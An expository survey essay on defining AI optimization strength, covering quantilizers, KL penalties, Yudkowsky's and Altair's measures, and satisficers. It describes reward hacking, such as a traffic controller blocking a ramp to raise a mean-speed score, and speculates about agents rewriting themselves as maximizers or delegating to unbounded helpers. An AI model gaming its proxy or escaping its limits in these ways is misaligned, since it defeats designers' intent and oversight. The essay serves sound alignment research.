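# Can optimization strength be defined without a reference distribution?

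## What it means to optimize less hard, and what a reference distribution does

In AI safety research, optimization strength means how hard a system pushes toward its objective. Researchers care about it because the objective people write down is seldom exactly the one they intend, and the difference matters most when a system pursues the written objective to its limit. Several methods therefore restrain the system. The best known define restraint as closeness to a reference distribution, which is a probability distribution over actions, policies or outcomes that counts as "no optimization". Someone has to choose that distribution, and it is an open question whether optimization strength can be defined independently of that choice.

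Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used a simulator in which a program steers a fleet of autonomous cars where a ramp joins a highway. The real aim is a short average commute, but the program's score is the mean speed of all vehicles. Moderate effort, such as smoother merging, could raise the score and shorten commutes too. The program that trained hard on the score instead used its cars to block the ramp, so that nobody could join and the traffic already on the highway ran at full speed.

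Mean speed is here a proxy, the measurable objective a system gets in place of what its designers want. Both the proxy and the real aim can take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that one can compare outcomes, and gambles over them, by their averages. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) sets the two side by side. For a task $x$ and an answer $y$, let $R(x,y)$ be the intended reward and $\hat R(x,y)$ the proxy. A policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to answers, then has two averages:

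$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,R(x,y),\qquad \hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,\hat R(x,y).$$

Trouble begins when a change of policy raises $\hat J$ and lowers $J$. This is the usual meaning of "reward hacking".

A proxy can be informative on ordinary behaviour and still fail in this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model learns from one distribution of answers, and optimizing against it shifts the distribution toward answers that were rare or absent in the data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a text generator produces two common answers 49% of the time each and a rare one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious feature that the rare answer has, and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy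 is informative on ordinary output, where average quality is about 0.74. Sampling only from the best-scoring half of ordinary output yields the first answer 96% of the time and raises average quality to 0.88. Maximizing the proxy yields the rare answer every time, so average quality falls to 0.4.

Optimizing a little helped, but optimizing as hard as possible did damage. This pattern isn't guaranteed, but it is common enough that Taylor et al. (2016) listed "mild optimization" among the problems of AI alignment. The problem is to get a system to pursue an objective well enough and then stop, without searching for extreme solutions.

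### Eight plans and three references

To speak of more and less one needs a measure, and the usual one is the KL divergence. For a system that picks option $a$ with probability $P(a)$, and a reference distribution $D$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,D)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log_2\frac{P(a)}{D(a)}\ \text{ bits}.$$

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the divergence in terms of an observer who sees choices made by $P$ but doesn't know whether $P$ or $D$ made them. The divergence is the expected amount of evidence those choices give the observer in favour of $P$. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and infinite when the system sometimes does what the reference never does.

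Suppose a system must choose among eight plans with proxy scores 1 to 8, and it always chooses plan 8. A uniform reference gives each plan probability 1/8, so the system is $\log_2 8=3$ bits away from it. If the reference is instead based on people who rarely consider plan 8, and gives that plan probability 1/64, the same system is 6 bits away. If the reference is based on people who choose plan 8 half the time, the system is 1 bit away.

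| Behaviour | Uniform reference | Plan 8 has probability 1/64 | Plan 8 has probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plan 8 | 3 bits | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| Plan 7 or plan 8, at random | 2 bits | about 3.4 bits | about 1.4 bits |

Changing the reference can reverse the order of the two behaviours as well as stretch the scale. In the last column, always taking the top-scoring plan counts as milder than tossing a coin between the top two, even though the plans, the scores and the system are the same. On this measure, whether a behaviour is mild or extreme depends on the reference as well as the behaviour.

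### The quantilizer

The coin-tossing behaviour in the table is what a quantilizer does. Jessica Taylor proposed this design, and her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer picks at random, according to a reference distribution, from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of that distribution. Ties aside, the formula is

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ lies above the cut}\\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ lies on the cut}\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ lies below it.}\end{cases}$$

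With $q=1/4$ and the uniform reference, the top quarter consists of plans 7 and 8, and the distance is $\log_2(1/q)=2$ bits. Setting $q=1$ reproduces the reference. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer over the plans that have nonzero probability under the reference.

Its guarantee follows in one line. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$, and for any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

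$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference, and one with $q=0.01$ has at most 100 times. This holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is. Suppose plan 8 has a cost of 64 that the proxy omits, and the other plans have none. Drawing from the uniform reference then has an expected cost of 8, and the quantilizer with $q=1/4$ has an expected cost of 32, which is the most the bound allows. With the reference that gives plan 8 probability 1/64, a draw has an expected cost of 1. The quantilizer then picks plan 8 with probability 1/16, so its expected cost is 4. The guarantee limits cost only relative to the reference, so the quantilizer's safety depends on how safe the reference is.

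No other rule does better within those terms. *When to use quantilization* explains that an adversary who can hide the cost anywhere will hide it in the option whose probability the agent has raised the most, so the best defence is to put a fixed limit on the factor by which the agent raises any option's probability. But Carey (2019) showed, in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, that this argument also needs a limit on how much *better* an option can be than its proxy score. If hidden losses have a limit and hidden gains don't, plain maximizing or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

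Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed scores. They beat the maximizing agents on the true objective in all three tasks, but did clearly better than simple imitation of the human demonstrations in only one, a hopping robot at $q=0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in video pinball, the only task where the theory gave any guarantee.

### The KL penalty

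Developers of language models mostly use a softer device. They let the system maximize its proxy minus a charge for distance from the reference:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D),$$

where $U$ is the proxy and $\beta$ sets the price per bit. In tasks with many steps the divergence accumulates over the states that the system visits. For a single choice the best policy has a simple form, with $\pi(a)$ proportional to $D(a)\cdot 2^{U(a)/\beta}$. At a price of one point per bit and a uniform reference, the system chooses plan 8 about half the time, plan 7 a quarter of the time, and so on down, for a total distance of about 1 bit. Give plan 8 a reference probability of 1/64 and its share drops to about 10%, while plan 7 rises to 45%.

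A quantilizer caps the ratio $\pi(a)/D(a)$ for every option, whereas the penalty is proportional to the average of the ratio's logarithm, so single options can exceed any given cap. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the proxy, since doubling all the scores is equivalent to halving $\beta$. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't affect it. Both methods require $D$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes "budgeting policy drift" away from a trusted reference as a central remedy for proxies that fail under strong optimization.

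### Why one might want to do without a reference

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the question "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" In practice they come from imitation. A model learns to predict what people do, and the penalty then keeps the system close to that model. Cohen and colleagues showed why this can be unsafe even when the people are perfectly safe. A good predictor must assign some probability to actions it has not learned to rule out. Suppose a careful person would never choose plan 8, but the model of that person gives it a probability of 1/64. A system that always chooses plan 8 is then infinitely far from the person but only 6 bits from the model, and the penalty measures only the distance from the model.

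Their main theorem shows that the gap gets worse in new situations. After a simple event that has never happened before, there is a policy that earns nearly maximal reward while its total divergence from an ideal Bayesian imitator stays under a modest bound. The bound depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event and the objective, and it grows extremely slowly with the amount of training data. The theorem concerns an idealized predictor. When the same researchers fine-tuned an actual language model against a predictive base model, its behaviour was bad but not catastrophic, which supports part of the argument but does not test the alarming part.

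A reference can also be safe and too weak to be of use. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, examined this in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. They compared a cautious reference policy, a policy that hacks the proxy, and a policy trained on the true reward. Call their proxy returns $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_O$, and let $D_H$ and $D_O$ be the distances of the hack and the good policy from the reference. For a penalty weight $\lambda$ to put the good policy on top, it must be small enough that improving on the reference still pays, and large enough that hacking does not. When the hack lies further from the reference than the good policy does, that means

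$$\frac{J_H-J_O}{D_H-D_O}\;<\;\lambda\;<\;\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}.$$

Often no penalty weight is suitable. With KL as the distance and policies that smoothly favour better-scoring actions, a suitable weight existed in all ten runs of one grid world and in none of the runs of the other three. With policies that nearly always take the best-scoring action, the counts for the four worlds were four, five, zero and zero out of ten. Without a suitable weight, the good policy loses, but the comparison covers only three fixed policies, so some compromise might still do tolerably well under a penalty. The paper's own remedy needs no reference policy, but it has to start from data free of hacks, so it relies on trusting the data instead.

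Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied cases with no adequate reference policy. Their traffic program had only a policy copied from a few driving demonstrations, and their insulin-dosing program had only one copied from a few expert examples. A strong penalty keeps the system close to the copied policy's poor performance, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. They judged that no choice of $\beta$, with any of the distance measures they considered, was likely to come close to the best policy. They therefore repaired the proxy, using simulated human preferences between the system's behavior and the weak reference's. The reference only had to provide a useful contrast for these comparisons, and even a randomly initialized one worked.

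### What a definition could measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from the hope that optimization might be measurable on a single scale across very different settings, as information is in bits. But "how hard is it optimizing?" can refer to the outcome a system reached, the policy it followed, or the search that found the policy, and the answers can differ even when there are only eight possible plans.

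Suppose three systems all end up with plan 8, the best of eight plans. The first drew it from a hat, the second examined every plan and took the best, and the third followed a stored instruction to use plan 8 without examining any. If we measure outcomes by counting those at least as good, as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, all three systems score 3 bits because only one plan in eight qualifies. If we instead compare their policies with the uniform reference, the first scores 0 bits and the other two score 3. If we measure search, the second did eight evaluations and the others did none. A quantilizer may examine all eight plans thoroughly and restrain only its choice among them.

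Whichever of these a definition measures, it should give designers a quantity they can adjust, as $q$ and $\beta$ do now, if it is to serve as a restraint. Being adjustable does little by itself to make a system safe. *Embedded Agency* warns that optimizing harder by changing the quantilizer's setting seems to improve performance while it raises risk, until a failure that may be sudden. A scale would help most if a given value meant the same thing from one task to the next.

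The reading should also not depend on how someone describes the options. A uniform reference fails this requirement, even though it looks neutral. If plan 1 is split into 57 variants that differ only in the colour of their folder, the list has 64 entries. Plan 8 then has probability 1/64, and choosing it counts as 6 bits of optimization instead of 3.

Finally, a system should not be able to satisfy the measure by building a stronger helper. Suppose plan 7 starts a second program that maximizes the proxy without limit. The quantilizer with $q=1/4$ on the uniform reference starts that program half the time, yet its own distance stays at 2 bits. MIRI's answer was that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if such delegation is very unlikely under its reference. That may well work, but the protection then comes from the reference. Without one, the definition would have to either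 count the helper's effort or secure reflective stability, meaning that an agent changing itself or building successors approves only designs that share the relevant trait.

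## 2008 to 2012: counting the outcomes at least as good

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed measuring optimization strength by how unlikely chance would be to produce a result at least as good. He did so in two blog posts, *Optimization* in September and *Measuring Optimization Power* in October. The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without putting numbers on the gaps, and a rule $\mu$ that gives every set of outcomes a size. For a finite list of outcomes, Yudkowsky wrote, "you can just count" them.

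To score an outcome $x$, collect all the outcomes that rank at least as high, find the share of the whole space $\Omega$ that they fill, and take the negative logarithm:

$$S(x)=-\log_2\frac{\mu(\{y:\,y\succeq x\})}{\mu(\Omega)}\ \text{ bits}.$$

If a system achieves the second-best of eight outcomes, 2/8 of the outcomes are at least as good as the one it achieved, so it scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

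Yudkowsky used a logarithm because good results are often extremely rare. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets scores from unrelated choices be added. If a system picks plan 8 in two separate choices among eight plans, only one of the 64 possible pairs is as good, so it scores 6 bits, 3 for each choice. An outcome can score high even if better ones were possible. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Hardly any arrangement of its roughly $10^{29}$ atoms would be a car at all, so it scores high even though faster and safer cars could exist.

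The choice of ordering also needs care. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then declares that the resulting sequence was the goal, only one sequence in $2^{30}$ is as good, so the coin scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard was to credit a system with a goal only when doing so shortens the total description of what happens. Stating this goal takes 30 bits and saves only 30, so the coin gets no credit. Some systems have no ordering to use. If gene variant A outcompetes B, B outcompetes C and C outcompetes A, "at least as good" is undefined, and Yudkowsky didn't count the cycling between them as optimization.

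He meant the score partly as evidence of an optimizer, because a highly improbable success suggests that one is at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer being present, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. To make the inference, we also need to know how probable the result is with an optimizer present, but the score gives only the probability without one.

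### What counting takes for granted

Counting still uses a reference distribution, the uniform one, because it gives every entry on the list the same weight. Suppose plan 8 comes in eight variants that differ only in the colour of their folder. The list now has 15 entries, eight of them tied for best, so achieving plan 8 scores $\log_2(15/8)$, or about 0.91 bits, instead of 3. Splitting plan 1 instead, as in the earlier example, raises the score.

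For single outcomes this only stretches or squeezes the scale, because a better outcome never scores less than a worse one. Averages are less robust. When a system's results vary, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the expected score, and then relabelling can change which of two systems comes out ahead:

| Behaviour | Eight plans | Plan 8 split into eight variants |
|---|---|---|
| Always plan 8 | 3 bits | 0.91 bits |
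| Always plan 7 | 2 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Plan 8 with probability 3/5, otherwise plan 5 | 2.2 bits | 0.72 bits |

The gambling system beats the steady one on the first list and loses to it on the second. These averages also don't depend on how much better plan 8 is, so the table would be the same whether its utility were 8 or 8 million. Yudkowsky recognised that judging a plan with uncertain results requires a utility function, and suggested asking how many possible plans have at least as much *expected* utility. That requires a measure over plans, so we again have to decide how to weight them.

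We can't "just count" when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a machine makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, tries to make them small, and produces one with a side of half a metre. If we spread probability evenly over side lengths, half of the possibilities are at least as good, so the machine scores 1 bit. If we spread it evenly over volumes, only an eighth are, so it scores 3 bits for the same cube, although both distributions are "uniform". Whole numbers are worse, because no probability distribution gives every whole number the same weight.

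*Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore makes the reference explicit. It replaces the share of the space with $D(\{y:\,y\succeq x\})$, the default probability of an outcome at least as good as $x$. In an example from the discussion under the post, a robot tidies a room that its owner thinks would otherwise be tidy with probability 1/2048. This scores 11 bits, whereas counting the two possible states, tidy and untidy, would give 1 bit.

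Yudkowsky had already said in October 2008 that the score depends on how probable an event would be "in the absence of optimization". He also noticed that people use different baselines for this. Someone who sees a solution at once gives it a high default probability and isn't impressed by it, however hard a chimpanzee would find it. He thought people said that AI had made no progress partly because they measured machines from a baseline of ordinary human competence, well above random noise.

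### Rarity, effort and value

An early objection was that the score leaves out effort. Tim Tyler pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* that if we ignore time, resources and the number of options examined, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's post had already suggested dividing the score by the resources used, but as a measure of *intelligence*, which he defined as efficient optimization.

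Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reopened the question in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). He told Tyler that the original score already covers resources indirectly, because it depends on what the system achieves. An AI that will be smashed in a year and spends that year on an unfinished search achieves nothing and scores zero. Tyler answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would then get different scores. Armstrong accepted this. The score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the power available to it, so an algorithm on its own doesn't have one. Tyler conceded that his objection was largely ineffectual. But this makes the score harder to use as a restraint, because a program that stays under a given number of bits on a laptop may exceed it in a data centre.

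Dividing by resources wouldn't settle how to compare tasks, either. Another commenter under Armstrong's post compared subtraction with SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. If one program must find the 300-digit binary number that gives $z$ when added to $x$, and another must find the only assignment that satisfies a formula with 300 variables, each has one right answer among $2^{300}$ candidates, so each success scores 300 bits. But subtraction is trivial, while nobody knows a polynomial-time method for SAT in general. The rarity of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how sophisticated the method that found it must be.

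Armstrong objected that a solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better, and he didn't think an AI that found it was one to fear. A reply in the comments attributed this to the task. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to get one of them, and a hundred more bits can add no more than 0.01. That defends the definition, but it also makes the number of bits a poor warning of danger, because the last hundred bits add almost nothing to the stated objective and may still do great harm to something it omits.

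A later example, from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, separates rarity from effort more clearly. An agent has two buttons that are equally easy to press. One produces the possible world the agent most prefers, and the other produces a taco. Suppose that, of a billion possible worlds, only one is as good as the agent's favorite, and half are at least as good as the one with the taco. Counting worlds gives the first button about 30 bits and the second 1 bit.

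A different reference removes most of the gap. If "no optimization" means pressing a button at random, the perfect world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The commenter who devised the example considered a similar fix, using a reference that reflects how easy things are to get, so that a taco is more likely by default in Berkeley than in a desert. But the commenter argued that working out those default probabilities is "the entire problem". Someone who already knew how likely each result was in each place would have most of what the measure was supposed to provide.

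### The world without the optimizer

Such probabilities could describe what would happen in the absence of the optimizer. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), the AI safety researcher Alex Altair tried to make the phrase "in the absence of" precise and got stuck. It could mean deleting the matter that makes up the optimizer, leaving that matter in place but inert, or supposing that the optimizer never existed. One can at least picture these alternatives for an AI in a box, but it is much harder for evolution or a forest fire, both of which Altair counted as optimization processes. And if a description of the world includes the optimizer, it is unclear which world without it corresponds to a given world with it.

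A commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI that affects the world only through a network cable, every possible signal would get equal probability. The advantage is that this separates skill from physical power. A paralysed person doesn't count as less capable for being unable to raise an arm, because the comparison includes only signals that the person's brain can send. Altair objected that many optimizers have no clear output channel, that equal probabilities still need a justification, and that random output can be very destructive. A car whose controls are operated at random will hit things, whereas a car with no driver stays where it is. Leaving the car parked therefore counts as an achievement when compared with random driving, but not when compared with having no driver.

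Garrett Baker raised a more basic objection in the 2023 discussion. If the score depends on improbability, then learning more about how a system works should make its results less surprising and so less optimized. On this view, a programmer who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew where it would end up could no longer call it one. Altair replied that surprise should be judged from the viewpoint of someone who assumes there is no optimizer. Knowing that the robot works doesn't change the chance that the room would be tidy without it. If the owner lowered their estimate of that chance to 1/4096, the robot's score would rise to 12 bits.

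One critic objected that, given full knowledge of the world, things can go only one way, and the alternative exists only in somebody's head. The response was to replace the imagined alternative with a controlled experiment that records what happens in the messy room with the robot, and then in an identical room without it.

I think that answers Baker's objection for the robot, but somebody still has to choose the range of conditions in which the experiment measures frequencies. If the second room is an exact copy of the first and nothing enters it, it will presumably stay untidy every time, which makes the default probability zero and the robot's score infinite. To get a probability of 1/2048, the experimenter has to let conditions vary, perhaps by admitting flatmates who very occasionally tidy up. The result then depends on which flatmates the experimenter admits and for how long.

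Abram Demski's *Meaning & Agency* (2023) raised a problem that comes before any experiment. It used Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but confidently predicts the arrival. To score the friend, we compare the journey with one in which the turns are random. But the visitor's own beliefs don't provide this baseline, because the visitor knows that the friend knows the way and so expects to reach the airport whatever the turns. Getting the baseline means forgetting the friend's competence while remembering the roads, the car and everything else. Demski suspected that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget. If so, we can use the score only to check an agent that we have already found.

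The objection is strongest for evolution, markets and anything else without an obvious boundary. It is weaker for an AI system that engineers are trying to restrain, since they know which program they would switch off. Even then, the boundary may become unclear once the system has copied itself, hired people or started other programs.

### Altair's rate of change

Altair's own proposal avoids scoring a final outcome against a ranked list. It uses expected utility, written $E$, and asks how fast the system is raising it. He wanted the result to be positive when $E$ rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization strength to produce exponential growth in $E$, because he thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves and so earn growing returns. The plain rate of change $E'$ satisfies the first wish and not the second. Dividing by $E$ gives exponential growth,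 but gets the sign wrong when $E$ is negative. That left

$$\text{strength}=\frac{E'}{|E|}.$$

Unlike the 2008 score, the formula also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Altair imagined two optimizers that reach equally good worlds, each with the same default chance of doing at least that well. Both get the same number of bits under the 2008 score, but the first seems more impressive because the second missed far better worlds that it could have reached.

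The denominator depends on utility's arbitrary zero. If $E$ is 10 and rises by 1 a day, the strength is 0.1 a day. Adding 90 to every utility changes no preference but lowers the strength to 0.01 a day. Subtracting 10 from every utility instead makes the formula divide by zero. Altair tried to defend a natural zero, the point at which an optimizer has no resources and can't do anything. A commenter replied that this confuses the value of the present world with the means to improve future ones. If utility had to have a zero, the commenter suggested, it could be whatever would happen without the agent or the expected result if the agent acted at random, both of which bring back a reference.

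Another commenter preferred to use $E'$ alone, for simplicity. This removes the problem of the zero, though the number still changes with the unit of utility. The measure also relies on an implicit comparison with a world without the optimizer, because $E$ rises only if the forecast at each moment leaves out what the system will do next. Altair took the expectation over entire futures, so an observer who knew exactly what the system would do would count the benefits from the start, and for that observer $E$ would not rise as the system worked. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) judged Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

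Altair later returned to scores based on ranking, and in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) he dealt with systems that drift up the ordering by themselves. He takes the number of bits a state gains over some period and subtracts the average gain across a set of starting states. If a system climbs from 2 bits to 5 while the average gain is 1 bit, its "counterfactual optimization" is 2 bits. This corrects for improvement that would have happened anyway, but it requires deciding which starting states to include in the average.

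### Does every measure hide a reference?

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the most sweeping sceptical claim, arguing that any attempt to do without a counterfactual prior (a reference distribution over what would have happened otherwise) will end up equivalent to some choice of one "while pretending it is 'objective'". The commenter's example was a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break. If a million outcomes on the list break the laws of physics and the one that obeys them is ranked highest, any stone scores about 20 bits for obeying gravity.

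For scores of outcomes the claim is close to a theorem. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and give them any rising scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ with $s_1=0$. Now define

$$D(x_i)=2^{-s_i}-2^{-s_{i+1}}\ \text{ for } i<n,\qquad D(x_n)=2^{-s_n}.$$

These numbers are positive and add up to 1, and the probability of doing at least as well as $x_i$ is exactly $2^{-s_i}$. Yudkowsky's formula with this $D$ therefore returns the scores we started with. If someone tries to avoid a reference distribution by scoring the eight plans by rank, from 0 to 7, this is the same as assuming that plan 1 happens by default half the time, plan 2 a quarter of the time, and so on up to plans 7 and 8 with 1/128 each. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) called numbering states in this way "an unjustified hack".

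However, the construction works for any rising numbers, whatever the reason for choosing them, so it proves less than the sceptic wanted. It doesn't show that the person who chose the numbers was relying on a belief about defaults. Scoring by rank has an advantage over counting, because if plan 8 comes in eight equally good colours, all eight versions share one rank and still score 7. Its weakness is that adding a new plan between plans 3 and 4 raises the score of every plan from 4 upward by one bit. Later researchers hoped that the length of an outcome's description would supply less arbitrary weights.

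It also matters where the reference comes from. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski distinguished between systems that choose from an explicit set of candidates and systems that act once in the world. For the first kind, the set is part of the problem, so comparing the choice with a random candidate is "fairly objective". For the second, someone has to construct the alternatives. A program that picks the best of a thousand stored designs therefore has a reference, but one that everyone with the file can agree on. Duplicates in the file can still change the score, and this kind of agreement doesn't help with an AI acting in the open world.

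The claim fails for measures of search. Counting evaluations distinguishes a system that examines all eight plans from one that follows a stored instruction to use plan 8. No distribution over outcomes can reproduce that difference, because both systems produce the same outcome.

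## 2011 to 2016: satisficing, and mild optimization named as an open problem

An agent would not need a measure of optimization strength to limit itself if it could simply stop once its result was good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing in the 1950s. In AI safety, a satisficer is usually an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. The threshold is a single number, so a satisficer appears to need no reference distribution.

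Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether choosing less than the best can be rational. Michael Slote argued that it can be, using everyday cases such as accepting a fair offer for a house instead of holding out for the highest one. Philip Pettit objected that anyone who recognizes a better option has a reason to take it, so turning it down is irrational unless something else counts against that option.

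Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treated satisficing as a rule for when to stop looking. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first adequate meal, while an optimizer continues to the end of the line or until time runs out. A subtler optimizer stops when the expected benefit of looking further is smaller than the cost. The satisficer needs less information, because satisficing doesn't require estimating the chance of finding something better. But if all the options are already in view and ranked, Schmidtz found it hard to see the point of taking anything but the best. He justified satisficing in small matters by the larger aims it serves, since time saved on choosing toothpaste can go to something more important. He also distinguished satisficing from moderation, since someone who will settle for being a millionaire by thirty is a satisficer but has immoderate wants.

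Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argued that the two sides were partly discussing different things. Some people aim for as much of a good as they can get, but accept less because something else matters too, such as another person's rights. Others want only a certain amount and have no use for more. Tucker reserved the word "satisficing" for the second attitude. He concluded that the existing defences supported only the first and that the main objections to the second failed, which left no good argument for or against satisficing in his sense.

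The distinction matters for machines even if the question of rationality doesn't. An AI that maximizes a score subject to a constraint can gain from any gap in the constraint, while an AI that is indifferent to a higher score gains nothing from the gap.

### Painting one car pink

Yudkowsky used the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer would paint the car and stop. The obvious way to get this behavior is to give the AI a utility function that is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that painting a second car adds no utility.

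With this function, however, expected utility is the probability that a car is pink, and there is nearly always some way to raise it. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats one with a 0.999 chance. The AI could therefore go on to guard the car, paint spare ones and check its cameras for faults. If every plan has an alternative that uses slightly more energy and is slightly more likely to succeed, the AI will use all the energy it can get. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described the same problem with an order for exactly 1,000 paperclips.

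A second approach is to set the threshold on expected utility, so that the AI may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. An ordinary paint job with a 0.96 chance is acceptable, and the AI has no reason to look for a plan with a higher chance. But the rule also permits extreme plans, such as covering the planet with pink cars, because they too have a better than 0.95 chance of producing one.

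People often use "satisficer" for two different designs, which a commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) separated with an example. Let $N$ be the number of paperclips an agent makes, and suppose that 9 are enough. The first design maximizes $\mathbb{E}[\min(N,9)]$, so paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility. The second accepts any option with $\mathbb{E}[N]\ge 9$. Suppose each agent is offered a gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so the second agent accepts. The first values the gamble at only $9\times10^{-100}$ and would much rather have one paperclip for certain. Capping the utility protects an agent from such gambles, but the agent is still a maximizer and will keep trying to raise its probability of having 9 paperclips from 0.999 to 0.9999.

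A threshold on expected utility can also be wasteful. *Other-izing*, Yudkowsky's article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 and an available policy with expected utility 0.98. It could follow a worthless policy about 3% of the time and still meet the threshold, since $0.97\times0.98$ is just over 0.95.

### How a satisficer chooses among acceptable options

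A threshold divides the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but the agent still has to choose among the acceptable ones. In the earlier example of eight plans with scores 1 to 8, a threshold of 7 leaves plans 7 and 8. If the satisficer picks each with equal probability, it behaves exactly like the quantilizer with $q=1/4$ on the uniform reference distribution.

The same holds for any satisficer that draws options from a distribution $D$ until it finds an acceptable one. If $G$ is the set of acceptable options, it picks each of them with probability

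$$P(a)=\frac{D(a)}{D(G)},\qquad a\in G,$$

which is the formula for a quantilizer with $q=D(G)$.

The designer of a quantilizer sets $q$, and the system may fail if the task is too hard for that setting. The designer of a satisficer instead sets the required score, and $q$ becomes as small as the task requires. If the reference gives plan 8 a probability of 1/64, a threshold of 8 puts the satisficer 6 bits away from the reference, and the bound on expected cost rises to 64 times the reference's expected cost. A satisficer therefore has no built-in limit on optimization strength, even when it chooses at random among acceptable options.

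Many search programs take the first acceptable option they find rather than drawing at random. The order of the search then takes the place of the reference distribution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested satisficing as a safeguard, and Taylor and colleagues thought it would work if the system found easy strategies before extreme ones. Bostrom acknowledged that a satisficer might still choose an extreme strategy. If the task is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, for example, the first strategy a clever system considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and this may well pass the test.

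One can also work backwards from a satisficer to a reference, whatever rule the satisficer uses to pick among the acceptable options. For any $q$ between 0 and 1, the reference gives each acceptable option $q$ times the probability that the satisficer picks it, and spreads the remaining $1-q$ over the unacceptable options. The quantilizer with that $q$ and that reference behaves exactly like the satisficer. Because this works for any $q$, the behaviour alone doesn't determine the number of bits. The satisficer that tosses a coin between plans 7 and 8 is 2 bits from the uniform reference, but about 10 bits from a reference under which people choose one of those two plans once in a thousand times.

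A satisficer doesn't need a distribution in any ordinary sense. It could always take the lowest-scoring acceptable option, which requires only a preference ordering, and researchers later developed designs of this kind that aim for a target value. But an ordinary paint job and a bizarre plan with the same chance of success get the same score, so such an agent still needs some way to choose between them.

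By 2015 Armstrong had come to think that the main problem with satisficers was the lack of a rule for choosing among options that meet the threshold. He described an agent that can meet its goal by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could just press the button, but before pressing it, it could also turn itself into a maximizer or send out a helper to convert the universe into cream cheese. All of these options meet the threshold, so satisficing alone gives the agent no reason to prefer the least disruptive one.

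### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Armstrong's 2011 argument concerned one of those options, an agent rewriting itself as a maximizer. If $A$ is an agent and $U$ the utility function, then in general

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid A\text{ maximizes }U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid A\text{ satisfices }U].$$

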